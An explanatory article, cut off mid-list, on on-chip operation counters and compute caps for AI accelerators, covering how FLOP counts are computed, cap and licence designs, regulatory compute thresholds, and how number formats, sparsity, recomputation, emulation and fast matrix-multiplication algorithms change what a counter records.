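# On-chip operation counters and compute caps for AI accelerators

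## What are on-chip operation counters and compute caps?

An on-chip operation counter is a circuit that keeps a running total of the arithmetic operations a chip has done. A compute cap is a limit on that total, and the chip stops or slows down when it reaches the limit. AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are chips that do the matrix arithmetic of AI models far faster than ordinary processors. Interest in capping them comes mostly from people who work on AI regulation and export controls. They want to limit the computation that goes into an AI system without relying on the owner's figures.

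*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and classifies on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. However, commercially available chips already contain many of the necessary components.

### The arithmetic inside an accelerator

An AI model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a chip multiplies the input data by these weights, layer after layer, and nearly all of the computation is matrix multiplication (a matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers). To compute each entry in the product of two matrices, the chip multiplies each number in a row of the first matrix by the corresponding number in a column of the second and adds each result to a running total. One multiplication followed by one addition is a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. If the first matrix has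 m rows and k columns, and the second has k rows and n columns, the product has m × n entries and each requires k MACs, for a total of m × k × n MACs.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. People usually count a MAC as two operations, so the matrix product above takes 2 × m × k × n FLOP. FLOP/s is a rate, operations per second. Chip makers write it "FLOPS", which is often confused with the plural of FLOP. The factor of two is also easy to miss. *How to Think About TPUs*, an online guide to Google's chips, gives a speed of around 200 trillion multiply-adds per second, which is around 400 trillion operations per second if the multiplication and the addition are counted separately.

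Matrix units, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction, set accelerators apart. Nvidia calls them tensor cores. Google's first TPU had a single large one, a grid of 256 × 256 = 65,536 small multipliers. Data moved through the grid in waves, and each intermediate result went straight to the neighbouring multiplier instead of out to memory and back. At 700 million clock ticks a second, the grid could perform about 46 trillion MACs, or 92 trillion operations, per second. Those operations were on 8-bit integers, so a counter that included only floating-point operations would have missed nearly all of them.

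Developers use accelerators for two jobs, training and inference. Training sets the model's weights. The chip runs examples through the model (the forward pass), works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass), adjusts the weights, and repeats this over a very large dataset. Inference uses the finished model, for example to answer a question, and needs only the forward pass. Both jobs run the same MACs on the same matrix units, so a count of operations alone can't be used to distinguish training from inference, and a cap on the count limits both.

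### The peak rate of an H100

How quickly would a counter fill up? For an H100 the upper bound follows from the parts list. The version that goes into large servers has 132 processor blocks with four matrix units in each, according to Nvidia (2022), which calls the blocks streaming multiprocessors. The remaining ingredient is how much one matrix unit does in one tick of the chip's clock. *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, works this out from earlier generations. A matrix unit did 64 MACs per tick on the V100 and 256 on the A100, and the H100 doubled the A100's figure to 512, which is 1,024 operations. So:

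132 blocks × 4 matrix units × 1,024 operations = 540,672 operations per tick

540,672 operations × 1.83 billion ticks per second ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

This is the rate for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. Nvidia's preliminary figure at launch was a round 1,000 trillion. The same calculation gives the advertised 756 trillion for the plug-in card version of the H100, which has 114 blocks and a slower clock of 1.62 GHz.

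Nvidia's datasheet lists a different number for the server chip in the same format, 1,979 trillion. That figure assumes structured sparsity, a fixed pattern of zeros in the data (two in every four values) that lets the chip skip half of the multiplications. The figure includes the operations the chip skips, so it is about twice the "dense" rate of 989 trillion, which assumes no skipping.

At the dense rate, an H100 does about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day and 3.1 × 10²² in a year. Real workloads do fewer because the matrix units sit idle part of the time until data arrives. A workload's utilisation is the share of the peak rate it achieves.

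### The four parts of a cap

Any compute cap has to count the work, store the total, compare it with a limit, and act on the result. These are separate pieces of engineering, and the cap doesn't work if any one of them fails.

Accelerators already contain performance counters, registers that tally events such as floating-point operations and memory accesses so that programmers can debug and tune their code. But O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that users can control and reset these counters, which makes them unsuitable for enforcing a cap. They use the term "secure meter" for a counter that the owner cannot reset or alter. A secure meter need not count operations directly. It could instead count clock ticks, which are simple to track, harder to tamper with, and give a rough idea of the arithmetic done.

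Switching the chip off must not reset the total. This requires a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only rise and that survives loss of power.

A chip can easily compare its operation count with a limit, but deciding how the limit is set is harder. A limit fixed permanently at the factory can't be corrected later. If the limit can change, the chip must be able to tell a genuine new limit from one the owner made up, usually by checking a digital signature before accepting it.

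Finally, the chip has to enforce the limit when the count reaches it, for example by shutting down or slowing to a fraction of its normal speed. The enforcement has to affect circuitry that the chip needs for useful work, because the owner could ignore an alarm.

### Lifetime caps, per-period caps and licences

If the limit were 10²¹ operations, for example, an H100 running at its dense peak would reach it in about 12 days. The effect on the owner depends on whether the count ever resets.

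A lifetime cap limits the total work a chip may ever do, so after those 12 days (or 29 days at 40% utilisation) the chip can do no more. This design doesn't need an external clock, a network connection or anyone to issue permissions. But if the factory sets the limit too low, nobody can raise it later.

A per-period cap allows a fixed number of operations in each period. If the same 10²¹ operations were a monthly allowance, the H100 could run all year at about 39% of its peak, a limit many owners would hardly notice. But the chip would have to keep track of the date, and it couldn't do that just by counting its own clock ticks, because they stop when the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks among the components that designers would have to protect, since an owner who could speed up the clock would get the next month's allowance early.

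A licence is a digitally signed message that grants one particular chip a set amount of further work, so the decision to allow that work is made outside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues compare licences to temporary passwords that expire when the work is done, after which the operator has to get another one to resume full use. If the chip can check the message without a network connection, the scheme is called offline licensing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version in which a stored "usage allowance" shrinks as the chip works and a new licence tops it up.

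Some licences expire after a set time rather than a set amount of computation. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. With either kind of licence, the issuer can refuse to renew, a power that a lifetime cap gives no one. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) explained in Wired that a government could use this power to cut off access to AI training.

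### Why limit arithmetic at all?

Regulators use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for what the model can do. This has a decent empirical basis, since models have improved fairly predictably as developers put more computation into them. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computation in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade. Chips are also easier to control than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, because advanced chips are physical objects that come from a handful of companies.

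The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it imposes extra duties on the model's developer, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. What counts as an operation under such rules can be unclear.

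Developers themselves report the compute figures used to apply these thresholds. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of checking reported training compute. A secure meter could provide one. A cap might make the report unnecessary, because if the chip itself enforces the limit, its owner may not have to tell anyone what the chip was doing. O'Gara and colleagues count this as a privacy advantage.

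*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on Yoshua Bengio's website, makes the boldest version of the claim. It proposes limits on the total FLOP of a training run, among other rules, and argues that checking compliance on the chip would remove the need for chip registries or human inspections. The argument about inspections depends entirely on meeting another of the memo's requirements, that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering. CNAS expected that governments would still need to track who owns the chips and carry out some inspections for tampering.

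The hardware also doesn't match the laws, which set a threshold per model, whereas a counter measures one chip. A single H100 would take about 320 years at its dense peak to reach 10²⁵ operations, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips. With 10,000 of them, each chip's share of a 10²⁵ run is 10²¹, the limit in the illustration above. With 20,000, every chip could stop at half its limit and the model would still reach the legal threshold. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches one response, considerably more complex than a counter and a limit, in which chips attach their counts to the data they exchange so that the whole job's operations can be totaled.

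Training compute is an imperfect proxy, and even a perfect counter would not fix that. The EU's threshold is fixed, while the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Ansari also lists ways to get a capable model from a training run below the threshold, such as transferring abilities from a larger model or using more computation during inference.

### Where the idea came from

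The idea of metering a computer against its owner's wishes dates from the 1990s, and the original motive was billing. *Remote Auditing of Software Outputs Using a Trusted Coprocessor* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999; first presented in 1996) described a small computer in a tamper-resistant casing that plugs into a customer's machine. The device could record how long a program ran or how often the customer used it, much as an electricity meter records consumption. About once a month, a central computer would read the meter remotely and send a bill. Schneier and Kelsey had pay-per-play video games and pay-per-page databases in mind.

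The device measured the use of software, not arithmetic, and it reported to a central office, which a self-enforcing cap wouldn't need to do. But Schneier and Kelsey had already faced the central difficulty that the person with the strongest motive to cheat possesses the hardware. Their solution was to run an essential part of each program inside the sealed device, so that a customer who removed the meter would lose the program too. Petrie's design applies much the same principle to an AI chip. It would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling logic that the chip can't work without.

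The proposals for AI chips date mostly from 2024 and grew out of export controls more than rules on training. The United States had restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China, but smugglers were evading the restrictions. A chip that needed a current licence would be worth less to them. In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out the CNAS proposal, in which a security module on each data-centre chip would stop the chip from operating without up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a valid licence. They saw verifying the amount of computation in a training run as a later use of the same hardware.

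Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, came closer to an operation counter in the same year. Their scheme combined licences, meters and "throttling actions" that cut the chip's performance when no valid licence was present. The meters could track multiply-accumulates, memory traffic, energy or running time. Intel was already selling similar licences, which unlock extra functions on chips its customers own. The RAND group noted that the H100 has counters for many of the relevant quantities, and suggested adapting those and adding logic to enforce a maximum set by the licence.

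## How do number formats, sparsity and software change what one operation is?

The meters in the RAND scheme could track multiply-accumulates (MACs), and for a plain matrix product that count is nearly unambiguous. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a realistic size for a large language model, takes 4,096 MACs for each of the 4,096² entries in the product. The total is 4,096³ ≈ 6.87 × 10¹⁰ MACs, or 1.37 × 10¹¹ operations if each multiply and each add counts as one. An H100 at its dense BF16 peak would take about 0.14 milliseconds.

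*Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) counts exactly n³ multiplications and n²(n − 1) additions for n × n matrices, because the first product in each running total isn't added to anything. For n = 4,096, the total is about 0.01% lower than if every product required an addition, which is a negligible difference. Much larger differences arise when chips use shorter numbers or skip multiplications by zero, or when programmers reorganise the calculation so that the same answer takes more or fewer steps.

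### Multiplying in 4 bits, adding in 32

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store a number. BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller multipliers, so designers can fit more multipliers on a chip. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the matrix units of a Blackwell GB200 work twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and four times as fast in FP4. On a Blackwell GB300, FP4 is six times as fast as BF16. At equal utilisation, a GB300 would therefore reach a cap on the raw number of operations six times sooner in FP4 than in BF16.

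Four bits allow only 16 patterns. In FP4 these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most of a model's weights are far smaller than 0.5, so the software stores a scaling factor alongside them. NVFP4, Nvidia's version of the format, has one 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 16 numbers and a 32-bit one for the whole matrix. If the largest number in a block is 0.03 and the scaling factor is 0.005, the chip stores 0.03 as 6. It stores 0.0098 as 2, which stands for 0.010, so the short format introduces a small rounding error.

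To multiply two such matrices, a matrix unit takes 16 numbers from a row of one and 16 from a column of the other, multiplies them in pairs and adds up the products. It then multiplies this partial sum by the scaling factors of the two blocks and adds the result to a running total in a 32-bit format. Engineers call this use of short inputs and longer totals mixed precision. Only the inputs of a "4-bit operation" are therefore 4-bit, while the additions, which make up half of the usual operation count, use longer numbers.

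The usual count also leaves out the scaling. Each entry of the example product needs 4096 / 16 = 256 partial sums, or 4.3 billion across the whole matrix. If the chip multiplies each partial sum by two scaling factors, it does 8.6 billion extra multiplications, about 6% of the usual count of 1.37 × 10¹¹. MXFP4, the format in *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026), uses blocks of 32 instead of 16, which halves the extra work.

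### What "trained in FP4" means

FP8 training is now common, and since 2025 developers have moved much of the arithmetic to 4 bits. In 2025, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), once in the 4-bit format NVFP4 and once in FP8. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did slightly worse on coding.

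The method has since worked on a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained a model with 550 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. To measure how the 4-bit format affected training, the engineers copied the model at three points in the run, switched the copies entirely to BF16 and trained them a little further. Their training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, differed from the original run's by less than 0.4% on average. The run became unstable at one point, but switching to BF16 didn't fix that, so the 4-bit format probably wasn't the cause.

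Neither model was trained entirely in 4 bits, though. In the 12-billion-weight model, Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers (the layers that multiply by a weight matrix) in BF16, along with the attention calculations, which relate the tokens of a text to one another. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia kept the last 16 of 108 layers and several other parts in higher precision. Keeping some layers in higher precision seems to be necessary. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tried an improved recipe on a model with 8 billion weights. Training broke down after about 300 billion tokens when every linear layer was in NVFP4. With the last 15% of the network in BF16, it ran to the planned trillion tokens and finished with a loss within 1.2% of a full BF16 run.

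The recipes also add arithmetic. One unusually large value in a block can make its neighbours round to zero, so the software first blends the values by multiplying them by a small fixed matrix. Nvidia's 2025 recipe uses 16 × 16 matrices for this. Applying them to both inputs of the example product would add 0.8% to the count. Agrusa and colleagues use 128 × 128 matrices, which would add about 6%. These are ordinary matrix multiplications, but the formula 2 × m × k × n doesn't include them.

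Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the EU's threshold. Each linear layer requires three matrix products of the same size: one in the forward pass, and two in the backward pass to compute the gradients for its inputs and weights. Each weight used for a token therefore takes part in three MACs, or six operations. The model uses only 55 billion of its weights for any one token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion. The estimate is the same whether the operations were 4-bit or 16-bit.

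The format in a model's name or description is also a poor guide to what the chips did. Three examples from 2026:

- While adapting its model to FP4 after the main training, DeepSeek rounded many of the weights to FP4 and then converted them back to FP8 for the multiplication, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The weights had 4-bit values but the arithmetic was 8-bit.
- The experiments in *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) ran on Nvidia A800 chips, which have no FP4 circuits. The software simulated the format by rounding the numbers to values that FP4 could hold. This was slow enough that the "4-bit" run got twice as many chips as the BF16 run it was competing with.
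- In the compressed version of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a search program chose NVFP4, FP8 or BF16 separately for different parts of the network, within an average budget of 4.75 bits.

A counter meant to distinguish formats would therefore have to sit close to the multipliers and keep a separate tally for each format, rather than rely only on the owner's description of the job.

### Integers and single bits

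Taken literally, FLOP covers only floating-point operations, which excludes nearly everything that an integer chip such as Google's first TPU does. Current chips can do both kinds of arithmetic, and the two are getting harder to separate. *MixFP4* (2026) proposes a 4-bit format that stores each block of a matrix as either floating-point numbers or integers, depending on which suits the values better. A literal FLOP count would include the multiplications in only some blocks of such a matrix.

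Even shorter number formats can make multiplication unnecessary. If a model's weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, the chip needs no multiplier, because it can subtract, ignore or add each input depending on the weight.

Number formats can be as small as one bit. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) cites QuEST, a method for training language models with 1-bit weights and 1-bit activations (the intermediate values that pass between layers). If each bit stands for +1 or −1, the product of two values is +1 when the bits match and −1 when they differ. An ordinary processor can compare 64 pairs of bits with one logic instruction and count the matches with another. By the usual convention, those two instructions count as 64 MACs, or 128 operations, although neither instruction multiplies anything.

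Counting instructions instead wouldn't solve the problem. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Number of floating point operations in one HMMA instruction*, a user asked how many operations one matrix instruction performs. The reply was that there are too many variants to give a single number, and that the number also changes between chip generations. It pointed to separate counters for each format, down to 1-bit integers.

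### Structured sparsity

The structured sparsity behind the H100's doubled advertised rate requires at least two of every four consecutive weights to be zero, a pattern known as 2:4. Suppose four weights are 3, 0, 0 and 5, and the matching inputs are 2, 7, 1 and 4. The dense calculation is

3 × 2 + 0 × 7 + 0 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 26

and takes four MACs. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, explains how the chip shortens it. Software stores only the 3 and the 5, with a 2-bit index for each that records its original position. The matrix unit uses the indices to pick out the matching inputs, 2 and 4, and computes 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. That takes two MACs. The multipliers work no faster than before, but in each clock tick they cover twice as long a stretch of the row.

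Nvidia's advertised figure includes the operations for all four values in each group, although the chip skips two of them. If one of the matrices in the example product followed the 2:4 pattern, the chip would execute 3.44 × 10¹⁰ MACs, or 6.87 × 10¹⁰ operations, but the count under Nvidia's convention would still be 1.37 × 10¹¹.

With some software, the same work can be counted in three ways. *SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pattern milder than 2:4, in which only two of every eight weights are zero. The hardware has no mode for this pattern, so the software rearranges each group of eight weights into three overlapping groups of four that each obey the 2:4 rule. The dense method takes eight MACs for these eight weights. The chip executes six, two for each group of four, and the advertised convention would count twelve, four for each.

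In practice, the doubled rate is hard to reach. Qin measured speedups of 1.3 to 1.7 times over dense arithmetic in the lowest precision that each chip supported. On small inputs, the sparse method can even be slower than the dense one, according to *SpenseGPT* (2026). Setting half of a model's weights to zero can also make it much less accurate. In tests by Shao and colleagues, it cut the reasoning accuracy of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, from 54% to 15%. Developers can recover much of the loss by retraining, but few seem to do so. Two of the most popular open-source packages for running compressed models dropped 2:4 support in 2026 because hardly anyone used it.

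Sparsity is an even worse fit for training. The zeros have to lie along the direction in which the chip adds up the products. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the backward pass uses the transposed weight matrix, so a pattern that works in the forward pass no longer runs in the right direction. Researchers have looked for workarounds, such as applying the pattern to the activations during training (*ELAS*, 2026). But the dense rate is the relevant one for most large training runs, and estimates of their compute based on the advertised sparse rate will be wrong by a factor of two, even before accounting for utilisation.

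### Padding and recomputation

Unless zeros follow the special pattern, a matrix unit still multiplies by them, which takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Many of these zeros are only padding. Matrix units process blocks of a fixed size, and software usually divides a large product into tiles. With tiles of 128 × 128 entries, the example product divides evenly into 32 × 32 tiles. If the first matrix had 4,100 rows instead, the software would need a 33rd row of tiles, and the chip would do the arithmetic for 4,224 rows, 3% more than necessary. Texts of unequal length cause larger losses. If a developer pads a 600-token text to 1,000 tokens so that it fits in a batch with longer ones, 40% of the arithmetic on that text is wasted.

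Recomputation can increase the arithmetic in training by a third without changing the result. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, and for a large model these can take up more memory than the chips have. Training software commonly discards most of them and calculates them again when the backward pass reaches them. If it recomputes everything, each weight takes part in a second forward pass, and the count rises from six operations per weight per token to eight. Developers try to recompute as little as they can. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), which is about training models with a trillion weights at more than 10¹⁹ operations per second, cites a 2023 paper on this problem.

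It helps to separate the arithmetic a model needs from the arithmetic the chip executes, as engineers already do when they report utilisation. "Model FLOPs utilisation" includes only the operations the model needs, calculated from a formula, while "hardware FLOPs utilisation" includes every operation the chip executes. With full recomputation, a model figure of 40% corresponds to a hardware figure of 53%.

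The difference can decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold. A model that needs 8 × 10²⁴ operations is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but with full recomputation the chips would execute 1.07 × 10²⁵. An on-chip counter would record the higher number, because a repeated multiplication uses the circuits in the same way as a new one. To get the lower number, somebody would have to examine the software.

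### Building long numbers from short ones

Scientific simulations often use FP64, a 64-bit format for which AI chips have comparatively little hardware. Nvidia's Rubin chip can do 33 trillion FP64 operations per second on dedicated circuits, but Nvidia also quotes 200 trillion for FP64 matrix multiplication. The higher figure comes from emulation, in which software assembles an FP64 product from many low-precision ones (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026, *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*).

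The original Ozaki scheme splits a matrix multiplication into smaller ones, much as schoolchildren do with long numbers. Splitting 47 into 40 + 7 and 83 into 80 + 3 reduces 47 × 83 to four single-digit multiplications: 4 × 8, 4 × 3, 7 × 8 and 7 × 3. With the right number of zeros attached, the results add up to 3,901. The scheme cuts each FP64 matrix into seven or eight slices of 8-bit integers and multiplies the slices of one matrix by the slices of the other. Eight slices each would mean up to 64 matrix products, although the software can drop those that are too small to affect the answer.

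A newer version, Ozaki-II, needs fewer products because it works with remainders. For example, 23 × 31 can be computed using the divisors 9, 10 and 11. Dividing 23 by each leaves remainders of 5, 3 and 1, and dividing 31 leaves 4, 1 and 9. Three small multiplications, one for each pair of remainders, give 20, 3 and 9, and the 20 reduces to 2, its remainder on division by 9. The only whole number below 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 9 is 713, the correct answer. To match FP64 accuracy, Ozaki-II needs 15 or 16 divisors, most of them close to 255, and one 8-bit matrix product for each.

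With 16 divisors, the example product takes 16 × 1.37 × 10¹¹ = 2.2 × 10¹² operations, against 1.37 × 10¹¹ on the dedicated FP64 circuits. The 8-bit integer version can still be faster, because the chip has much more 8-bit hardware than FP64 hardware. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that it became faster than the dedicated circuits at about this matrix size on Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI355X. All of them work for AMD, which competes with Nvidia, and they are sceptical of emulation as a general substitute. They estimate that it is suitable for less than 10% of scientific computing. Emulation also needs up to three times as much memory and is less accurate when the matrices mix very large and very small numbers.

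AI training doesn't need FP64, but the same method works with other formats, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) applies it to 4-bit hardware. If operations in one format are capped, a chip can still produce results in that format by using operations in another. A counter would therefore have to cover every format the matrix units can handle.

### Getting the same product with fewer multiplications

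Programmers can also lower the count. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the standard way takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the entries of the two matrices are a₁₁ to a₂₂ and b₁₁ to b₂₂, the seven products are:

m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂) × (b₁₁ + b₂₂)  
m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) × b₁₁  
m₃ = a₁₁ × (b₁₂ − b₂₂)  
m₄ = a₂₂ × (b₂₁ − b₁₁)  
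m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) × b₂₂  
m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁) × (b₁₁ + b₁₂)  
m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂) × (b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries of the answer are sums and differences of these:

c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇  
c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅  
c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄  
c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

For single numbers, this takes more operations overall, since it saves one multiplication but raises the number of additions and subtractions from 4 to 18. But the formulas also work if each entry is itself a matrix. If both 4096 × 4096 matrices are split into quarters, the method needs seven products of 2048 × 2048 matrices instead of eight, which take 7 × 2048³ = 6.01 × 10¹⁰ MACs. The 18 additions and subtractions of quarters add only 7.5 × 10⁷ operations, because adding two matrices takes one operation per entry. Counting each MAC as two operations, the total is 1.20 × 10¹¹, about 12% below the standard count.

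For a long time this saving was mostly lost on real chips, because the extra additions require moving a lot of data in and out of memory. Earlier implementations on processors and graphics chips began to help only once matrices reached somewhere between about 900 and 20,000 rows, according to *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures*. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents software that chooses between the standard method and a range of faster ones based on matrix size. The tests covered 960 matrix sizes from three AI models. On Nvidia's H20 in BF16, it was on average about 7.5% faster than the best standard software.

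They report speed as 2 × m × k × n divided by the time taken, whichever method the chip used. On this measure their software often exceeds the hardware's theoretical peak, because the chip executes fewer operations than the formula includes. A counter in the matrix units would record the seven smaller products but miss the 18 additions, which run on other circuits. The omission hardly matters here, because the additions are less than 0.1% of the total.

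Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, reduced this to 48 for matrices of complex numbers, and *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, then reduced the accompanying additions, subtractions and scalings from 315 to 204. If each of the example matrices were cut into sixteen blocks, their method would take 1.03 × 10¹¹ operations, 25% below the standard count. The improvement over two rounds of Strassen is only about 2%, so AlphaEvolve's discovery would matter less for a compute cap than it did for mathematicians.

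"The arithmetic a model needs" can't usefully be defined as the smallest number of operations that would do the job, because nobody knows that number and the best known value keeps falling. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) alone improved the record for 207 different matrix shapes. In theory, the count could fall much further. To multiply two n × n matrices, the standard method takes a number of operations proportional to n³, and Strassen's method, applied repeatedly, takes about n^2.81. OpenAI proved in 2026 that the exponent can be brought arbitrarily close to 2.25. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result more simply. These exponents describe how the work grows as matrices become enormous. They leave out constant factors, which can be huge, so the new result doesn't give a usable count for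 n = 4,096.

### One matrix product, nine totals

The table below counts the operations in the example again. The last column multiplies each operation by the length of its inputs in bits, much like the chip speed rating in US export rules. It excludes the scaling factors and the longer running totals.

| How the chip computes the 4096 × 4096 × 4096 product | Operations executed (× 10¹¹) | Operations × bits (× 10¹²) |
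|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, standard method | 1.37 | 2.20 |
| 16-bit, 2:4 sparsity | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 16-bit, one level of Strassen | 1.20 | 1.93 |
| 16-bit, one level of the 48-multiplication method | 1.03 | 1.65 |
| 8-bit, standard method | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| 4-bit, standard method | 1.37 | 0.55 |
| 4-bit, half of the multiplications skipped | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 64-bit, dedicated circuits | 1.37 | 8.80 |
| 64-bit, from sixteen 8-bit products | 22.0 | 17.6 |

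The rows aren't perfect substitutes. A 4-bit product is less accurate than a 16-bit one, and sparsity works only if half of the weights can be zero. For the formats that AI developers use, the operation counts differ by at most a factor of two. Weighting by bits raises that to a factor of eight. With the 64-bit rows included, the highest total is 32 times the lowest in unweighted operations and 64 times in weighted ones.

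In the table, emulated FP64 takes 16 times as many operations as dedicated FP64 circuits, though only twice as many after weighting, which seems fairer to a scientist whose chip is capped. But a developer who moves from 16-bit to 4-bit training would use up a weighted allowance at a quarter of the rate, even though the model may be almost as good.

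## Which unit could a cap be written in?

A 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one under EU guidance on training compute, but only a quarter as much under US export rules, which weight each operation by the bit length of its inputs. Instead of operations, a cap could limit the chip's clock cycles, its energy use, or the data it moves to and from memory.

Ideally, a unit would be easy to measure on the chip, rise in step with useful training work, and still make sense for chips not yet designed. It would also treat number formats alike, so that an owner couldn't get more out of an allowance just by changing format. No candidate unit meets all four criteria. Treating formats alike can mean giving equal weight to each operation or to each second of the chip's time.

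### What the laws count

Article 3(67) of the EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". An assignment only stores a value, so a literal reader could count each MAC as three operations: the multiplication, the addition and the storing of the new running total. The definition also leaves out integer arithmetic.

The European Commission (2025) gave developers something more practical in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For standard large language models it accepts the formula 6 × weights × tokens, which implies two operations per MAC. Developers should count every operation equally, whatever its floating-point precision. They can also work from the hardware:

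C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip and U is the utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with a billion weights took 370,000 H100-hours to train. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the formula gives roughly 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

The Commission accepts any method, provided that the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the Act's threshold. A wrong guess about utilisation alone can produce an error that large. If the chips in the example ran at 35% of their peak, an ordinary figure for a large training run, instead of the assumed 50%, the estimate would be off by 30%.

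The guidelines also restrict which operations count. Developers can leave out recomputed activations, safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model whose abilities they transfer to the new one. But they have to include the computation that generates private synthetic training data, even for data they throw away.

A circuit that counts multiplications can't make any of these distinctions. Recomputation alone would be tolerable, because it adds at most a third to the count. The correct figure is therefore no more than 25% below the recorded one, which is within the Commission's margin. Failed experiments are a bigger problem, because there is no fixed limit on how much computation they use.

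American lawmakers have used a broader phrase, "integer or floating-point operations". Executive Order 14110 defined a floating-point operation in nearly the same words as the EU's Act, but its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ covered integer operations too. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. The order also covered computing clusters, and Ansari gives the limits as 10²⁰ operations per second combined with networking at 100 gigabits per second. The order didn't specify a number format. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at the dense BF16 rate, or about 50,500 in FP8, where the chip is twice as fast.

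State laws have used the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" since the order ended. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ such operations. New York's RAISE Act originally referred to "computational operations" and added a cost test of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The threshold is now 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the count includes later training as well as the original run.

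This wording covers integer chips, but read literally it also covers the integer operations that computers constantly use for tasks other than matrix arithmetic, such as calculating memory addresses. Neither state's definition mentions MACs, number formats or sparsity. A cap would need a more exact definition.

### Weighting operations by length

US export controls contain one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Commerce Control List*, the Commerce Department's catalogue of restricted goods, rates chips by Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

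TPP = 2 × (peak MACs per second, in trillions) × (length of the inputs in bits)

The definition resolves most of the ambiguities that the state laws leave open:

- A MAC counts as two operations, and integer and floating-point MACs count alike.
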